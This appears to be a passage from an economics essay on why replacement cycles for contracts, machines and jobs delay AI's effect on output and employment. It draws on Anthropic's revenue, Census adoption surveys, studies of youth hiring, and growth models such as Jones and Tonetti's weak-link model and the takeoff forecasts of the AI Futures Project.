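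The short life of a model version also affects which customers developers pursue. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model version has to earn back its value within about four months, which favours customers who can start using it within weeks. A haulage company that won't replace its trucks until 2032 will buy from whichever developer leads then, so today's leader has little reason to spend much on winning its business now.

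## What the spread of AI so far shows

If old contracts, machines and jobs slow AI's spread, AI should appear first in new spending, new hires and young firms. Total employment and output should change later, as those contracts, machines and jobs are replaced. If better AI leads firms to replace them sooner, firms should also be ending contracts early and laying off people whose work AI can do. Fast-growing AI sales fit either prediction, since firms can add AI without replacing what they already have. The view that takeoff can happen before AI spreads through the economy predicts neither pattern.

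### What Anthropic's revenue shows

In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. He guessed that this growth would slow somewhat in 2026.

His 2025 figure matches Anthropic's *run-rate*, which is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. It can't be the company's revenue for that year. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows the company's announcements, notes that Anthropic reported a run-rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025, more than $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May. The accounts Anthropic published in October, when it applied to sell shares to the public, show much less revenue for 2025 but very fast growth since. The figures below come from *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic's growth slowed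 and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The figure for early 2026 is the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure.

| Period | Revenue | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | $5.6 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $19 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $46 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $68 billion |

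Revenue that grows tenfold in a year grows 78 percent a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew faster than that in the second quarter of 2026, at 144 percent, and slower in the third, at 47 percent. If revenue had kept growing tenfold a year from the end of 2025, its annual rate in the third quarter would have been about $38 billion. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, so customers' use grew faster than their spending.

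Even $68 billion a year is only about 0.14 percent of the $50 trillion that Patel says the world pays in wages. The money also comes from fairly few buyers. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September. Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 percent of this year's revenue came from customers it later found had broken its usage rules.

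### New money or old contracts

Revenue figures don't show which budget a customer's money came from. A firm might pay for Claude by cancelling an older software product, leaving a job unfilled, dropping a rival AI supplier or spending more overall. Only some of these mean that firms are ending old arrangements early.

The accounts of established software companies suggest that most of the money spent on AI was additional or came from outside software budgets. In the third quarter Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year, well above the roughly $46 billion that Salesforce expects for its financial year, yet Salesforce says its customer losses are close to their lowest ever. If a tenth of that $68 billion had come out of Salesforce contracts, Salesforce would have lost about 15 percent of its revenue, nearly twice its usual attrition. But the same sum spread over hundreds of software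 vendors would be hard to see, and many of their customers have not yet reached a renewal date.

Existing contracts may even have helped Anthropic. Nearly half its revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A company with an account at one of these cloud providers can often buy Claude through it without taking on a new supplier, which shortens the legal and purchasing checks that Amodei described.

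According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), the filing also shows that about 80 percent of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver, less than its revenue in the previous three months. Salesforce had $66.3 billion at the end of July, equal to about 17 months of its revenue.

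So AI spending can grow within weeks, and could shrink as fast, because customers have few commitments. Anthropic is trying to change this by offering lower usage prices to businesses that sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend and no right to cancel. If many accept, AI will have an installed stock of its own, and rivals with better models will have to wait for those contracts to end.

By the end of September, Anthropic itself had made long-term commitments to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. In November it priced its shares at $83, enough to raise about $79 billion for the company before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Customers will have to supply most of the rest. In February, Amodei had cited uncertainty about how fast AI would spread as a reason to hold back on computing power. The commitments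 suggest that the company has since become more confident of demand, although much of the capacity is for developing future models.

### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses from a pool of 1.2 million. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", which also covers uses such as marketing or bookkeeping. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025 under the old question, and jumped to about 18 percent under the new one. That jump reflects the change in wording rather than a surge in adoption.

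Under the new question alone, AI use rose from 17.3 percent of businesses in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In health care and social assistance it rose from 18.1 to 27.6 percent. Health care is ahead of the average on this measure, even though it is one of the sectors where slow diffusion seems most likely. Its lead may be due to how much of the working day its staff spend on notes and paperwork.

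A change in wording will cause another break in the series. After an executive order renamed AI, the Census Bureau began asking businesses on 19 October whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with the old name in brackets (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). A business owner who uses a chatbot for letters may hesitate to call it superintelligence.

Other surveys give much higher figures, mainly because they cover different firms and count different things. Ramp, which provides companies with cards and software for managing spending, counts businesses that paid for an AI product during the month. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes what appears to be the same data as covering "all businesses", but the sample is Ramp's own customers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's figure with the Census Bureau's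 and with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 36 percent of respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

| Whom the figure covers | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses (Census Bureau), September–October 2026 | Any business function, last two weeks | 24.6% |
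| Ramp's US business customers, September 2026 | Paying for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Firms in four countries, published February 2026 | Actively using AI | 69% |
| Organisations of 1,719 people in 97 countries, May–June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

The Census figure is the best guide to how many American businesses use AI, but a poor guide to their share of the economy, because it counts a corner shop the same as an airline. Across recent surveys, an average of 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, up from about 30 percent in February. The average was between 21 and 24 percent in every size group below 50 employees. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of a Census working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026,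 or 32 percent when each firm is weighted by its number of employees. The 32 percent is the share of people who work at a firm that uses AI, many of whom may never use it themselves.

If replacement inertia slows adoption, young firms should use AI more, because they have little to replace. Yotzov and colleagues find higher use among younger firms, and also among more productive ones. In the Census data, firms with one to four employees use AI slightly more than those with five to nineteen. Small firms are often new, but many are not, so this is only weak evidence that new firms use AI more.

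In the Census data, the share of businesses not using AI fell from 82.7 to 75.4 percent in about ten and a half months, or by about 10 percent a year. By the turnover formula, half the remaining non-users would start within 6.6 years at that rate, which is about how long it would take to replace half of a group of machines that owners replace every ten years. The similarity is a coincidence, since few contracts stop a business from trying a chatbot, and some businesses, such as plumbers, may see no use for one.

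### How deeply they use it

More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey regularly used AI, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, about 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Their staff may use AI differently. Agents can also now work unattended for hours, so hours of human use will become a worse measure of AI use each year.

Spending suggests that some firms use AI far more heavily than others. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold, while the share of American businesses using AI rose only about 1.4-fold over roughly the same period. If Anthropic's market share and customer mix had stayed the same, the average business using AI would have spent more than eight times as much. The true increase must be smaller, because Anthropic probably also took business from rivals, and it sells abroad and to individuals. Still, most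 of the growth seems to have come from heavier use rather than new users.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) classified samples of what people and companies asked Claude to do. Among businesses that connect Claude directly to their own programs, 77 percent of use was automation, meaning that Claude did the task with little back-and-forth, compared with about 50 percent in the ordinary chat product. The most common business tasks also tended to be the more expensive ones, which Anthropic's researchers took as a sign that capability matters more to these customers than price.

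That supports the idea that better AI speeds adoption, at least among firms that have already adopted it, but it isn't evidence about firms that have never connected Claude to anything. Appel and colleagues also found that complex tasks need a lot of information about the business, and they suggest that some firms may have to modernise their data and reorganise before AI can do such work.

### Hiring and layoffs

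Jobs in most American firms have no renewal date, but people retire or resign, and the employer then decides whether to replace them. If employers find it easier to leave a post empty than to dismiss someone, AI should reduce hiring before it causes many layoffs. Beginners should be affected first, because they depend most on hiring.

Broad surveys show almost no effect on jobs. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Between December 2023 and February 2024, 2.8 percent of businesses reported an increase, 2.6 percent a decrease and 94.6 percent no change. Two years later the figures were 2.3, 2.0 and 95.7 percent, though far more businesses were using AI. The information sector was the only one where fewer than 92 percent reported no change.

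These answers are noisy. In the earlier round, 5.4 percent of businesses reported an effect from AI, slightly more than the roughly 5 percent that said they used it. The question also covers only the direction of a change, and a manager who left a few junior posts empty might well answer "no change".

Payroll data show a different result for young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to track employment by age. It ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell 13 percent relative to the least exposed, even in comparisons within the same firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay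 changed little.

Employment among 22-to-25-year-olds mostly reflects recent hiring, since nobody stays in the age group for more than four years. If everyone joined at 22, about two-thirds of the group in mid-2025 would have joined since late 2022, and a 13 percent fall would mean that employers were hiring about a fifth fewer beginners. If a firm with 1,000 employees normally hires 50 beginners a year and cuts that by a fifth, it ends the year with ten fewer people than it otherwise would have, or 1 percent of its staff. That could be a serious problem for new graduates and still not show up in a survey of total employment.

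In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum of Harvard studied résumé and job-posting data on about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to bring generative AI into its operations. From early 2023, junior employment fell at adopters compared with other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The fall came from slower hiring rather than more departures.

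Turnover would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. Employers facing almost any bad news stop hiring before they dismiss people. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic, cut back on hiring. A change in American tax law that year also made software development more expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern after leaving out technology firms and jobs people can do from home, so these explanations are less likely to account for all of it.

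A bigger difficulty is that the decline in hiring of beginners began around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, yet ten months later only 3.7 percent of businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Some employers may have cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, but then they were responding to forecasts and not to AI's performance. Firms that advertise for AI specialists also differ from those that don't, and might have hired fewer beginners anyway.

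In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. They found that AI had no effect on either and could rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent. AI users reported saving around 3 percent of their working time. But the data end in 2024, when AI could do much less than it can now, and the averages would not show losses that fell mainly on people who were never hired.

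None of these studies shows many existing jobs ending early because of AI. This supports the view that AI's effect on jobs was delayed up to 2025, when the payroll and résumé data stop. The evidence is weaker for 2026, because firms now have agents that can complete a day's work, while most of the published studies cover tools that helped people write an email or a few lines of code.

### Why productivity estimates disagree

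In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent, or about half a percentage point a year, with output 0.8 percent higher and employment 0.7 percent lower. Employees expected employment to rise by 0.5 percent.

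Estimates of AI's effect on the whole economy vary much more. In Liberty Street Economics' *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), the New York Fed economist Simone Lenzu says they range from a few percent of GDP over a decade to considerably larger gains if AI also speeds up innovation. Today's productivity figures can't resolve the disagreement because much of it is about AI's future effects, especially on research.

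Lenzu also describes a *J-curve*, in which productivity dips before it rises. Suppose a firm with 100 employees assigns five of them for a year to connect AI to its systems. Output falls by about 5 percent while the number of employees stays the same. The firm is in effect investing, but this shows up in the statistics mostly as lower productivity. If many firms do this at once, rapid adoption could temporarily appear to bring no benefit.

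Strong growth would also be hard to interpret. AI companies are spending heavily on chips, power and buildings, which raises output even if their customers don't become more productive. According to Lenzu, the data can look the same for years whether demand is overheating or AI has increased how much the economy can produce.

Official statistics may also attribute AI's effects to the wrong industry. *Is Software Eating the World?* (2026), a preliminary draft by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, examines this problem. AI doesn't have its own category in the national accounts, and a customer that rents it through the cloud usually records the cost as a purchased service instead of an investment. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million of services a year, buys $4 million of supplies and has 60 employees. It contributes $6 million to GDP, or $100,000 per employee. If a $1 million AI subscription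 replaces 20 employees, the contribution falls to $5 million, or $125,000 per employee. Without subtracting the cost of the AI, it would be $150,000 per employee. The $1 million is counted in the AI supplier's industry, so part of the insurer's gain looks like growth in software.

Price indexes cause a second error. If a developer charges the same price for a model that does twice as much, the real price has halved. An index that misses the improvement shows no change, so it understates how much AI customers are buying. Bontadini and colleagues built a trial index that corrects for quality, and on its own it suggests that AI will spread extensively in the coming years. Their wider estimates support a more cautious forecast, because firms have not yet made enough of the organisational changes that AI requires.

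The same researchers find that software accounted for about half of American labour productivity growth and of its acceleration since 2017. Industries that produce software make up about 6 percent of the economy outside farming but supplied more than 40 percent of the acceleration in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and equipment don't explain. Much of this came before generative AI, but it shows that a fast-moving sector can raise the national average while most other industries change little, as we would expect from the two-speed example in the turnover model.

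### Three ways to get the same small number

Suppose AI has raised measured national output by half a percent. Slow turnover could explain this if firms have moved 5 percent of their work to AI and gain 10 percent on it. Limited capability could explain it if half of all work already uses AI but gains only 1 percent. Poor measurement could explain it if a quarter of work uses AI and gains 10 percent, which raises output by 2.5 percent, but the statistics miss four-fifths of the increase. In the first case, large gains will come as contracts expire. In the second, they depend on better models or better use of them. In the third, many of the gains have already happened.

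Data on individual firms can separate these cases better than national totals can. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 69 percent of firms used AI and nine in ten reported no effect on productivity, so at least 59 percent used AI without noticing an effect. Access to AI was not the obstacle for those firms. That fits limited capability or shallow use better than slow turnover, though some may have been paying for AI alongside an old service they could not yet cancel. To find out, researchers would need to compare AI users whose old contracts have ended with similar users who are still paying for both.

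## Whether takeoff depends on turnover, and what forecasts should change

The evidence so far has come from firms that buy AI. The companies that develop it can use a new model as soon as they finish it, without waiting for a contract to expire. A *capability takeoff*, a rapid rise in what AI systems can do, could therefore come well before an *economic takeoff*, a rapid rise in output growth caused by AI. Renewal and replacement cycles can delay an economic takeoff. Whether they can also delay a capability takeoff depends on what AI developers need from their customers.

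### How capability could get ahead of output

Suppose a laboratory trains a model that makes its own programmers twice as fast. They finish the next model sooner, and that one makes them faster again. As long as the laboratory has enough computing power, this loop can continue without anyone outside renewing a contract or replacing a system. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which the loop produces a superhuman coder, an AI researcher and superintelligence within months of one another in 2027.

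The AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, now forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a simple calculation by one member, Daniel Kokotajlo. He estimates that AI already makes programmers at AI companies about twice as fast, a gain of 1 times their unaided speed. He thinks this gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make them about 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which points to spring 2028 without taking customers into account.

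Its inputs are uncertain. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the estimated speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, but the evaluation group METR measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study it thought understated the effect. Patel also cites a study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI but got about 20 percent less done.

Some forecasters go further and reject GDP as a measure of takeoff. Raising the output of a whole economy means designing products, building factories and winning customers from firms that have already paid for their equipment. Seizing political or military power might take much less. An AI that cost $1 million a day to run would be too expensive to replace clerks, but a government or a faction might still pay for it. A state could also keep its best systems secret, so they never affected output. On this argument, the world could pass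 a point of no return while growth was still about 2 percent.

European expansion is a partial precedent. European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world output did not accelerate sharply until the nineteenth century. The precedent is weaker for the leading countries than for the world as a whole, because Britain's population had already more than doubled between 1500 and 1700. Someone watching for an AI takeoff might likewise learn more from AI laboratories and software firms than from GDP.

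Under one common definition, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Slow turnover makes the four-year doubling hard to reach. If 10 percent of the remaining stock converted each year, a third of the economy would have converted after four years, and each converted unit would have to produce about four times as much as before for total output to double. An economy with very capable AI and ordinary replacement cycles could therefore go years without meeting the definition.

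### What developers need from their customers

AI developers do need customers to pay for computing power. In February 2026, Amodei warned Patel that a developer could go bankrupt, because it has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027, and the company could commit to $1 trillion of computing a year for five years. But if revenue then reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company.

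However, a shortfall in demand would not slow research immediately. Amodei described a company that splits its computing about equally between training new models and serving customers. If customers buy less than expected, the company can use the spare capacity for research, so it trains stronger models that year but loses money. The shortfall would hurt research later, when the company orders computing for future years.

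The delay might be modest. Amodei said the industry's computing capacity was growing about threefold a year. If weak sales cut a laboratory's growth to twofold for two years, it would have four times its original capacity instead of nine. That would put it about nine months behind at the old rate. The effect on capability would probably be smaller, because researchers could still improve models through better algorithms.

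Developers also don't need every sector to buy. Programmers and software firms can adopt AI quickly, and their spending can pay for computing long before hospitals or railways reconsider their systems. Anthropic's revenue ran ahead of the tenfold path in 2026, so slow adoption elsewhere had not yet held the company back. Slow adoption would matter more if developers needed trillions of dollars a year. Three trillion is about 6 percent of the world's annual wages, and software firms could not supply that much alone. Amodei expects the industry's revenue to reach trillions before 2030, even with slow diffusion.

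Patel suggested that if JPMorgan or Moderna would not use a data centre full of geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on AI research. The new companies would still need licences, factories and customers, but AI research would not, so research is the better answer to the revenue objection.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply differently, arguing that AI cannot progress far without use in the real world. Their argument is most convincing where laboratories cannot check their own results, as with the hospital sepsis tool that passed its developer's tests and then missed most cases. It is less convincing for programming, because AI developers use the systems heavily themselves and see at once when the code fails. A laboratory could therefore make rapid progress on AI research while progress on its medical systems still depended on hospitals trying them. It is unsettled whether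 the research progress would then carry over to medicine.

Research has bottlenecks of its own. If coding takes 40 percent of the time on a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast. In 2026 the AI Futures Project also changed its forecasting model to account for the need to train a new AI model before a better algorithm helps, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts. Training runs thus resemble machine purchases in the vintage models of the 1960s, though a laboratory replaces its AI models within months.

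Developers can still have much of the work to do when AI writes most of their code. AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 75 percent by 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, but human developers still review that code. AI agents also helped the company finish one complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier.

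Overall progress may speed up much less. Amodei told Patel in February that AI was writing 90 percent of the lines of code at Anthropic, but he estimated that coding models made overall development only 15 to 20 percent faster, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. He expected the speed-up to keep growing.

### How much growth turnover allows

For output, the turnover formula gives a rough growth forecast. Let s be the share of the economy that AI can affect, b the proportional gain in output from each converted unit, and h the turnover rate. If every fresh decision goes to AI,

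added growth in the first year ≈ s × b × h

Suppose AI affects 40 percent of the economy (s = 0.4), raises output by half wherever firms adopt it (b = 0.5), and 15 percent of the stock comes up for a decision each year (h = 0.15). AI then adds about 3 percentage points to growth in the first year. Once everyone has converted, output is 20 percent higher than it would be without AI. The table shows how quickly output approaches that level at three turnover rates, allowing for the shrinking number of units left to convert.

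| Turnover rate (h) | Output gain after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Eventual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 7.9% | 12.6% | 20% |
| 15% | 2.8% | 10.6% | 15.5% | 19.0% | 20% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 15.5% | 19.0% | 20.0% | 20% |

Doubling turnover from 15 to 30 percent nearly doubles growth in the first year but leaves the eventual gain unchanged. A larger gain per unit has a much bigger effect than faster turnover. If AI multiplied output sixfold wherever firms adopted it (b = 5), growth in the first year would rise by about 30 percentage points at 15 percent turnover, and output would eventually triple.

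Turnover would have to be as low as 1.5 percent a year, or one decision every 67 years, to hold that growth to 3 points. Of the assets whose service lives appeared earlier, only houses turn over that slowly. Slow turnover therefore firmly limits growth only when AI's gain is modest. A sixfold gain would also lead many owners to break contracts and scrap machines early, which would raise h.

But the formula overestimates the gain when b is large, because it assumes the converted firms' extra output is useful on its own. If architects could design six times as many houses, the extra designs would be of little use unless builders could also build more houses.

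### The weak-link model

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have built a growth model around this problem. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, divide production into tasks that people or machines can do. Every task is essential, and firms can only partly make up for a shortage of one by doing more of another. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily they can do so, and Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. If AI did tasks worth a share s of GDP at unlimited speed and nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by

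(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 1 percent. Unlimited AI for all cognitive work, estimated at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by about 18 percent. The result depends heavily on σ. At σ = 0.75, the same AI would make GDP 3.4 times as large.

Jones has since published an article on the subject. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published it, reports a gain of 19 percent from replacing all cognitive labour, which the calculation treats as half of the economy's inputs. With that share, the formula gives 19 percent if σ is 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) attributes to the model. The gain has hardly changed, but only because a larger share of AI-run work offsets a tighter bottleneck.

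The full model also includes research. Automation raises output, which pays for more research. That research improves machines and makes it worthwhile to automate more tasks. Jones and Tonetti run the model with two rates of improvement. In American private business since 1950, machines have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. In the computer industry, the gap was 9.5 points.

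The March 2026 version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) projects that if AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth will reach only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 will be only 13 percent above the old trend. If the whole economy's machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Jones's slides from a talk in May raise the figures for this fast scenario to 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040. The fast scenario starts with growth above 4 percent, though the American economy was growing at about 2.4 percent in 2025.

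In the fast scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. Under the historical pattern, it would take about 75 years to distinguish these outcomes in the data.

The model has no turnover lag. A firm switches a task to machines as soon as they become cheaper and can move its machines freely between tasks, and a new idea immediately improves every existing machine. Growth is slowed by the tasks that people still do and by the need to save in order to build more machines, but no firm is stuck with an old contract or an old vintage of machine.

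Even so, the data already include some turnover delay. Jones and Tonetti measured how quickly firms automated tasks between 1950 and 2023, and those firms were also waiting for contracts to expire and machines to wear out. Adding a further turnover delay to the historical scenario would count part of the wait twice. But the fast scenario applies the record of an industry with short-lived equipment to hospitals, railways and housing, so a turnover delay would lower that forecast.

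The measurements are also fragile. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". If firms actually automated tasks half as fast as estimated, the gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

### Objections to the weak-link model

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) raised five objections to an earlier version, but they concern the model's structure, which the March version keeps.

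His most direct objection is that a single stock of ideas improves all tasks in the model, whereas researchers would work hardest on the tasks that limit progress on the rest, because solving those would be most valuable. The single stock also means the model cannot represent AI that improves AI in particular. He also doubts that relationships estimated from decades of data will hold if AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work.

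Coey's fourth suggestion is to add digital workers as a third input that grows with investment in AI. This would change less than it appears to, because the model already counts an AI agent as a kind of machine. It would matter if digital workers could soon do the tasks that machines have historically done worst. Finally, the model treats people and machines as perfect substitutes within each task, so a better machine never makes a person faster at that task. A nurse or electrician with help from AI might be a less severe bottleneck than one working alone. Coey concedes that it is much easier to suggest extensions than to build models with them.

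Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, against 13 percent in Jones's fastest case, and attributes nearly all the difference to robots. If general-purpose robots can match a typical worker by about 2030, human labour stops being the bottleneck, leaving limits such as energy. On this view, historical data ending between 2017 and 2023 cannot show the change.

Robots that good would still take time to build. Suppose manufacturers made 600,000 general-purpose robots in 2030, about the number of industrial robots that factories installed in 2025, and doubled production every year. They would have built about 150 million by the end of 2037, close to the size of the American workforce. That would fit a boom before 2040, but it leaves little room for a late start or slower doubling. Factory capacity would cause this delay, since most of the robots would be additions to the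 stock rather than replacements for existing machines.

If general-purpose robots come late, weak links and slow turnover would both hold back growth. Suppose AI could do all cognitive work and weak links capped the gain at 18 percent. With turnover of 15 percent a year, annual growth would average about 1.3 points higher over the first ten years. With turnover of 5 percent, it would average about 0.7 points higher, close to Cowen's forecast of half a point. Someone who accepts both limits can therefore reach a forecast like his without assuming that most buyers reject AI.

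### What economists and forecasters expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to forecast the economy for given levels of AI capability. Their main sample was 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Of the 4,866 economists and AI specialists invited, only 121 were in the final sample, so people with a strong interest in the subject may be overrepresented.

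The researchers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. They told respondents that the scenarios described capability, and that regulation, social norms or integration difficulties could delay its use. Respondents therefore had to judge any deployment lag for themselves.

On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance and the moderate one 47 percent. Their median forecast, taking all possibilities into account, was still 2.5 percent annual growth for both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. Assuming rapid progress, they forecast 3.3 percent for the earlier period and 3.5 percent for the later one. AI specialists forecast 5.3 percent for the later period.

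Economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow and uneven diffusion. They pointed out that productivity gains came several decades after the adoption of electricity, cars and personal computers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Some also cited the years it takes to build power plants and data centres.

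Ordinary turnover cannot explain the whole pattern. With h at 15 percent, a single jump in AI capability adds most to growth at the start and only about a tenth as much fifteen years later. In the economists' rapid scenario, growth stays faster for decades, which requires AI to keep improving or some parts of the economy to convert very slowly. The economy in that scenario is 25 percent larger by 2050 than in their main forecast. That is a small gain for AI that beats people at most cognitive and physical tasks, so many respondents must have had other bottlenecks in mind.

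Karger and colleagues also found that respondents disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would progress. Better evidence on turnover and weak links could therefore narrow the range of growth forecasts more than better evidence on AI's abilities.

Forecasters who expect faster change usually omit these delays or assume they are short. *On Not Feeling the AGI* describes GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI that omits regulatory and social frictions and, by default, predicts about 30 percentage points of additional growth a year. The AI Futures Project says its forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as technically feasible. In Patel's interview, Amodei guessed at growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, after a delay of probably a year or two.

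| Forecast | Prediction | Deployment lag |
|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, economists' main forecast | 2.5% growth | Included in respondents' judgement |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid AI progress | 3.3%, later 3.5% growth | Included in respondents' judgement |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | 2.5% growth by 2075 | Partly included through past data |
| Jones, economy like computers | 13% growth by 2040 | Only that of the computer industry |
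| Patel's interview with Amodei | 10–20% growth | Probably one or two years |
| GATE | About 30 points of extra growth | Leaves out regulatory and social delays |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | An automated coder, perhaps by 2027 or 2028 | None, since it forecasts capability |

The AI Futures Project uses revenue as one of three guides to capability. It has found that the leading developer's annual revenue grows tenfold for every 15-point rise in a general index of AI ability. If sales shift from software firms to sectors with long contracts, revenue could grow more slowly than this relationship predicts while capability kept rising. A forecaster who overlooked the shift could mistake slow renewals for slow technical progress.

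The same group compared the world with the *AI 2027* scenario and found that progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace. At 75 percent of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group has since published another scenario, *AI 2040*, its newest work according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

### Which forecasts should move

GDP forecasts that assume firms use AI as soon as it works should be lower for the early years. In the example with an eventual gain of 20 percent, someone who expected the whole gain within five years should expect about half of it at a turnover rate of 15 percent and less than a quarter at 5 percent. Economists who have already allowed for slow diffusion, like most of those in the survey, should not subtract the delay again. There is a stronger case for lowering GATE's default forecast. But if AI tripled the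 output of firms that used it, in every part of the economy, turnover of 15 percent would still permit 30 extra points of growth in the first year. Lowering that forecast by much would require weak links or a smaller gain.

Forecasts should also put job losses later, to the extent that employers wait for workers to leave. Suppose AI could do 10 percent of all jobs, 15 percent of the workers in those jobs leave each year, and employers do not replace them. Employment would be 1.4 percent lower after one year, 5.3 percent after five and 7.8 percent after ten. Hiring would drop by about 10 percent immediately, so forecasts of when new graduates will be affected should hardly change.

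Economists in the survey seem to expect a shorter wait. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect the share of adults in the labour force to be 1.9 percentage points below their main forecast in 2030 and 3.3 points below it in 2050. More than half of the 2050 effect would come within about four years. That implies layoffs or early retirements, or faster job turnover than the 15 percent in the example.

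The adjustment to forecasts of established suppliers' revenue depends on the sector. If a software vendor's customers have evenly spread three-year contracts and all cut their spending by 40 percent at renewal, its revenue falls by 13 percent after one year, 27 percent after two and 40 percent after three. On average, those customers act 18 months after deciding that AI can do the work. An American bank would take more than eleven years to lose half its depositors. Forecasts of revenue from AI overlays need no such adjustment.

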